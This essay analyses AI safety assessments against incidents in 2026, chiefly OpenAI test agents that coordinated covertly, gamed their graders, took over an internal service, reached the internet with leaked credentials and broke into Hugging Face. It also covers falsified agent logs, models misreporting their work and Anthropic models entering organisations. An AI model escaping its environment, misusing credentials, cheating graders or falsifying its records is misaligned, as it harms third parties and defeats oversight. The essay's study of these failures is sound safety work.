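Airliners earned their reputation for safety through slow design changes and millions of flights, and AI models have neither. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, yet it behaved worse in two important respects. An engineer who alters a wing panel knows which part of the aircraft is new, but further training can change a model's behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect. The previous model's record is therefore weak evidence about the next one.

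Heavy use doesn't make up for a short record. Suppose people use a model a million times a day for 60 days without a serious incident. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the risk is below about 1 in 20 million per use, but at a million uses a day, that still allows up to one serious incident every 20 days. With ten times as many users, the limit per use would be ten times lower, but society could still face up to one incident every 20 days, because the record would still be 60 days long. To support the limit of 1 in 10 million a year that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration, a developer would need a clean record of 30 million years.

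Independent replication should be easier for AI than for almost any other technology, because a developer can give five teams exact copies of the same model, while nobody can build a second ammonia plant to repeat a test. The main obstacle now is access. OpenAI has published figures on how well its successive models predict text and proposes basing the capability limits on them, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The four assessors who signed agreements in November each cover a different topic, so they won't check each other's answers as the ammonia teams did.

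AI developers also get quick feedback on small failures, so they can easily check their methods against common mishaps, as Ord and colleagues recommend. Before a release, a company could record how often it expects a model to misreport its work, then compare that with the rate its monitors find in the first month. Even if the figures match, a reviewer should be only somewhat reassured about rarer and more dangerous behaviour, because a model that can hide its reasoning from testers may also be able to hide it from the monitors.

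## AI incidents compared with the assessments that came before them

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two days before the break-in, OpenAI had published a long safety assessment of one of those models, and an outside evaluator had published another in June. Readers can compare both documents with what happened, much as investigators compared NASA's memos with the loss of Challenger.

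### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, a model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of its models to see their full ability. It relied on a closed computing environment to keep the models off the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood Research, describes what the models did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of *agents*, each a copy of a model working on its own task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool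 the program that graded them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents reached the internet, found login credentials that other people had accidentally made public, and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the damage to the research model.

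### The assessments from before the breach

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the new models, is dated 9 July. METR (2026) published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June.

| Judgement before the breach | What came out afterwards | Could a reader have seen the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself | A GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, using a method that another agent had developed | Partly: the rating covered only the GPT-5.6 models |
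| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 overstepped its instructions more than its predecessor did, but rarely | About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for | Yes: the card reported a smaller incident of the same kind |
| OpenAI: the most serious cyber risks came from outsiders misusing the model | No outsider took part | Yes: the threat model listed only outside attackers |
| METR: OpenAI would probably catch dangerous misbehaviour | Staff had noticed some of it in May and June, and the tests continued | Partly: METR warned that it could not fully check |

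The breach does not clearly show that OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-5.6 "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". In a long-running search for flaws in widely used software, GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a complete attack. The security firm Irregular gave it 197 problems involving current software and hardware, and it solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. The research model did most of the work in the Hugging Face breach, and GPT-5.6 agents could use what other agents had learned, so the breach doesn't show what GPT-5.6 could have done alone.

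The second judgement is harder to defend, because the card contained evidence of the danger. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden files for login credentials and used them without permission. In another, which resembled the July incident on a smaller scale, AISI gave the model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service, using credentials it had found or was able to use, and set off a security alert at the institute.

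At least one reader noticed the underlying trait before the break-in. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi reviewed a preview version of the card and pointed to the model's "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" and to a problem with lying. He was judging the model's behaviour, so his judgement would have been just as sound if no break-in had followed.

OpenAI had answered the worry about overstepping by noting that the absolute rates were low. But a low rate per run can still be dangerous in a large test. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way out of its environment, and OpenAI launches 20,000 agents that act independently, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86%. That agent can then tell the others how it got out, and their chances are no longer independent. Treating them as independent would be a mistake similar to multiplying the failure rates of two generators that share the same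 bad fuel.

A more basic gap in the cyber threat model was that it did not include the model exceeding its instructions without an outside attacker, which OpenAI described elsewhere in the same card. The threat model concentrated on three scenarios in which an outsider used the model to do harm: an attack on industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on common software, and a theft from international banks. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI in June to list unauthorised actions by the model itself as a separate danger, during development as well as after release, as the company later did in *Path to Astra*, published after the breach.

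METR had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, which made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR nevertheless found the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported undesirable behaviour, so METR thought it would probably detect worse behaviour too. That inference was reasonable for the activity OpenAI was monitoring, but OpenAI later explained that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on coding work by its employees, not on research runs like the ones behind the breach. METR had warned that nobody without deep access to OpenAI's systems could confirm whether models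 were learning to evade monitors. Its reassurance was defensible on the evidence it had, but turned out to be a poor guide to how OpenAI would respond.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

The system card assessed a product. To judge OpenAI's decision to keep running the tests, we need to know what its staff had seen. OpenAI published most of this history in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
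|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through an unintended route, and around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of an internal service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' messages and to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
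| 5 July | Staff investigate after the service fails and discover the takeover |
| 5–6 July | Staff rebuild the service and block the weaknesses they know about |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

OpenAI may have had good reason to trust the closed environment at the beginning of May, but it no longer did by 7 July, because its agents had shown that they could find an unknown weakness, take control of a service and share what they learned. The repairs fixed the weaknesses that staff had found, but agents could still be expected to look for others. To justify resuming the tests, OpenAI would have needed evidence that the rebuilt environment could withstand the same kind of attempt. It resumed them a day after the rebuild, and agents were back on the internet the following day.

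Some people at OpenAI knew more than those making the decisions. Responders had found the agents' messages on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not appreciate the messages' significance. Similarly, Boeing's warning about Aloha's planes never reached the FAA's inspector. In both cases, an assessment could be unjustified even though no one person had all the evidence, because the organisation should have brought it together.

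It is less clear whether OpenAI complied with its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, but requires them during development only if the model reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models released to outsiders and includes internal models only in some cases. A research model at High could therefore go through testing without triggering the rule on safeguards during development.

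The result would be different if the research model had reached Critical. A model can qualify as Critical by carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In its report on the breach, OpenAI said its agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". That sounds close to the definition, although hundreds of agents working together differ from a single model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to rewrite its safety rules. The old rules, even if followed exactly, gave little protection against an accident in testing.

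### An ordinary lapse or a surprise

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, the breach was an ordinary lapse, and a competent reviewer with access to the files would have stopped the tests.

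OpenAI accepts part of this account, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the responders of 27 June did not need hindsight to find the messages and connect them to ExploitGym, because they had already done so when the on-call staff advised against stopping the test.

OpenAI also attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. Perrow might have called this a normal accident.

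Some of the three causes were easier to see than others. OpenAI had described the model's persistence in its system card, and its staff had seen the messages. Someone could have found the impossible tasks by looking for those that no model ever solved. OpenAI later found 198 of them among 898 tasks (22%). They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI could have paused or removed these tasks without knowing exactly what agents would do with them.

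More importantly, the causes had already combined in June, when agents working on ExploitGym took over an internal service. The size and organisation of the attack on Hugging Face may still have been surprising. METR and Redwood found agents running joint projects, with one agent assigning work to many others. A reviewer in early July could have objected to restarting the tests without predicting that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face, which no reviewer could have been expected to do. Similarly, Thiokol's engineers could recommend staying within the temperatures of earlier flights without knowing exactly how a joint would fail.

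Other evidence also suggests that part of the danger was hard to see. When OpenAI re-examined the research model's training, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, while the rate of serious cases had risen sharply. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase. OpenAI found it by searching old records after it knew what to look for, so the finding doesn't show that a reasonable reviewer would have searched for the same pattern in May.

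OpenAI also says that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next incident, because the company expanded it after studying this one. Testing it on incidents its designers had not seen would give stronger evidence. A better alarm also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June the test continued even though the alarm worked.

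### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic also disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If "misconfigured" means someone set up a test differently from the plan, the problem was a failure to follow the developer's own procedure. A person with access to the settings could have checked them before the test started, just as someone could have looked in the Nimrod's bay and seen that it had no fire suppression. A reader of a published safety report usually could not make that check.

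Fixing the settings would not be enough, because a safe test has to allow for human error, especially if a wrong setting gives a capable model access to real systems. A reviewer should therefore ask what else would have stopped the model after the first mistake. If nothing would have, the assessment was unjustified even before anyone entered the wrong setting.

The disclosure makes it harder to dismiss the OpenAI breach as a freak event, because two developers have now had trouble keeping their models inside a test, though possibly for different reasons. But two disclosures in one month don't show how often such incidents happen. After one company announces an incident, its competitors may look harder for their own or feel more pressure to report them.

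### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, before any release, because it behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. Jain said it would also continue without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

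The model had not caused an accident, so knowledge of one could not have biased this verdict. The reasons for the verdict also seem sound. If a model may recognise tests and behave better during them, a bad result is more informative than a good one. Suppose 20% of new models are too unreliable to release, and tests catch half of these but also wrongly fail 5% of acceptable models. A failed test then raises the probability that a model is unreliable from 20% to 71%, while a passed test lowers it only to about 12%.

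GPT-6.1 Astra failed the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't establish how dangerous it was, because a model can be worse than a good predecessor and still be safe enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Altman presented the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal product decision, saying that the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI might have cancelled an unreliable product even if it posed little risk to anyone else.

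The most useful comparison for the decision is the release of GPT-5.6 two months earlier. GPT-5.6 had also overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI released it with advice that users should supervise long coding tasks. In simulated chats, however, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than its predecessor, while GPT-6.1 Astra became more deceptive. The newer model's regression may also have been larger. An outsider would need results for both models on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI had become stricter.

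OpenAI could reasonably have become stricter after July, because the breach had shown what can happen when models ignore limits. But it would be unfair to conclude from the September decision alone that releasing GPT-5.6 had been unjustified. The people who approved it did not yet know about the Hugging Face breach, although some of their colleagues knew about the events of May and June.

### How far the reports can be trusted

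Most of the evidence about the warnings comes from OpenAI, which has the best access to the facts and a strong interest in how others interpret them. The METR and Redwood investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records its researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI set those dates. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The outside researchers could therefore say a lot about how the agents behaved, but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

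Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

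The two August reports also differ on important points. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while METR and Redwood think the agents were mainly looking for information about how the grading worked. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the two groups examined. These statements may concern different records, but they raise the problem that agents can falsify evidence about their own actions, a problem the Challenger investigators did not have with the O-rings.

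The system card and the later investigation also differ on how ExploitGym solutions were checked. In the card, OpenAI said that an automated judge checked whether models solved the tasks in the intended way. METR and Redwood understood that, in the July runs, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents expected. The card may describe a different set-up. Readers can't tell from either document, but a reviewer with access to the grading program could find out.

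The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal for deeper inquiries. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause, which could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry would be especially useful for testing OpenAI's account of its training, which the August investigation did not cover.

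Even a complete inquiry into one breach would not show how often the same warnings appear without a breach following. In one set of AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. If that rate predicted break-ins, the older model would have been the greater concern, yet OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of its kind. To judge how useful the warning of 27 June was, a reviewer would also want OpenAI's records of similar alerts, including those after which staff let a test continue and nothing went wrong.
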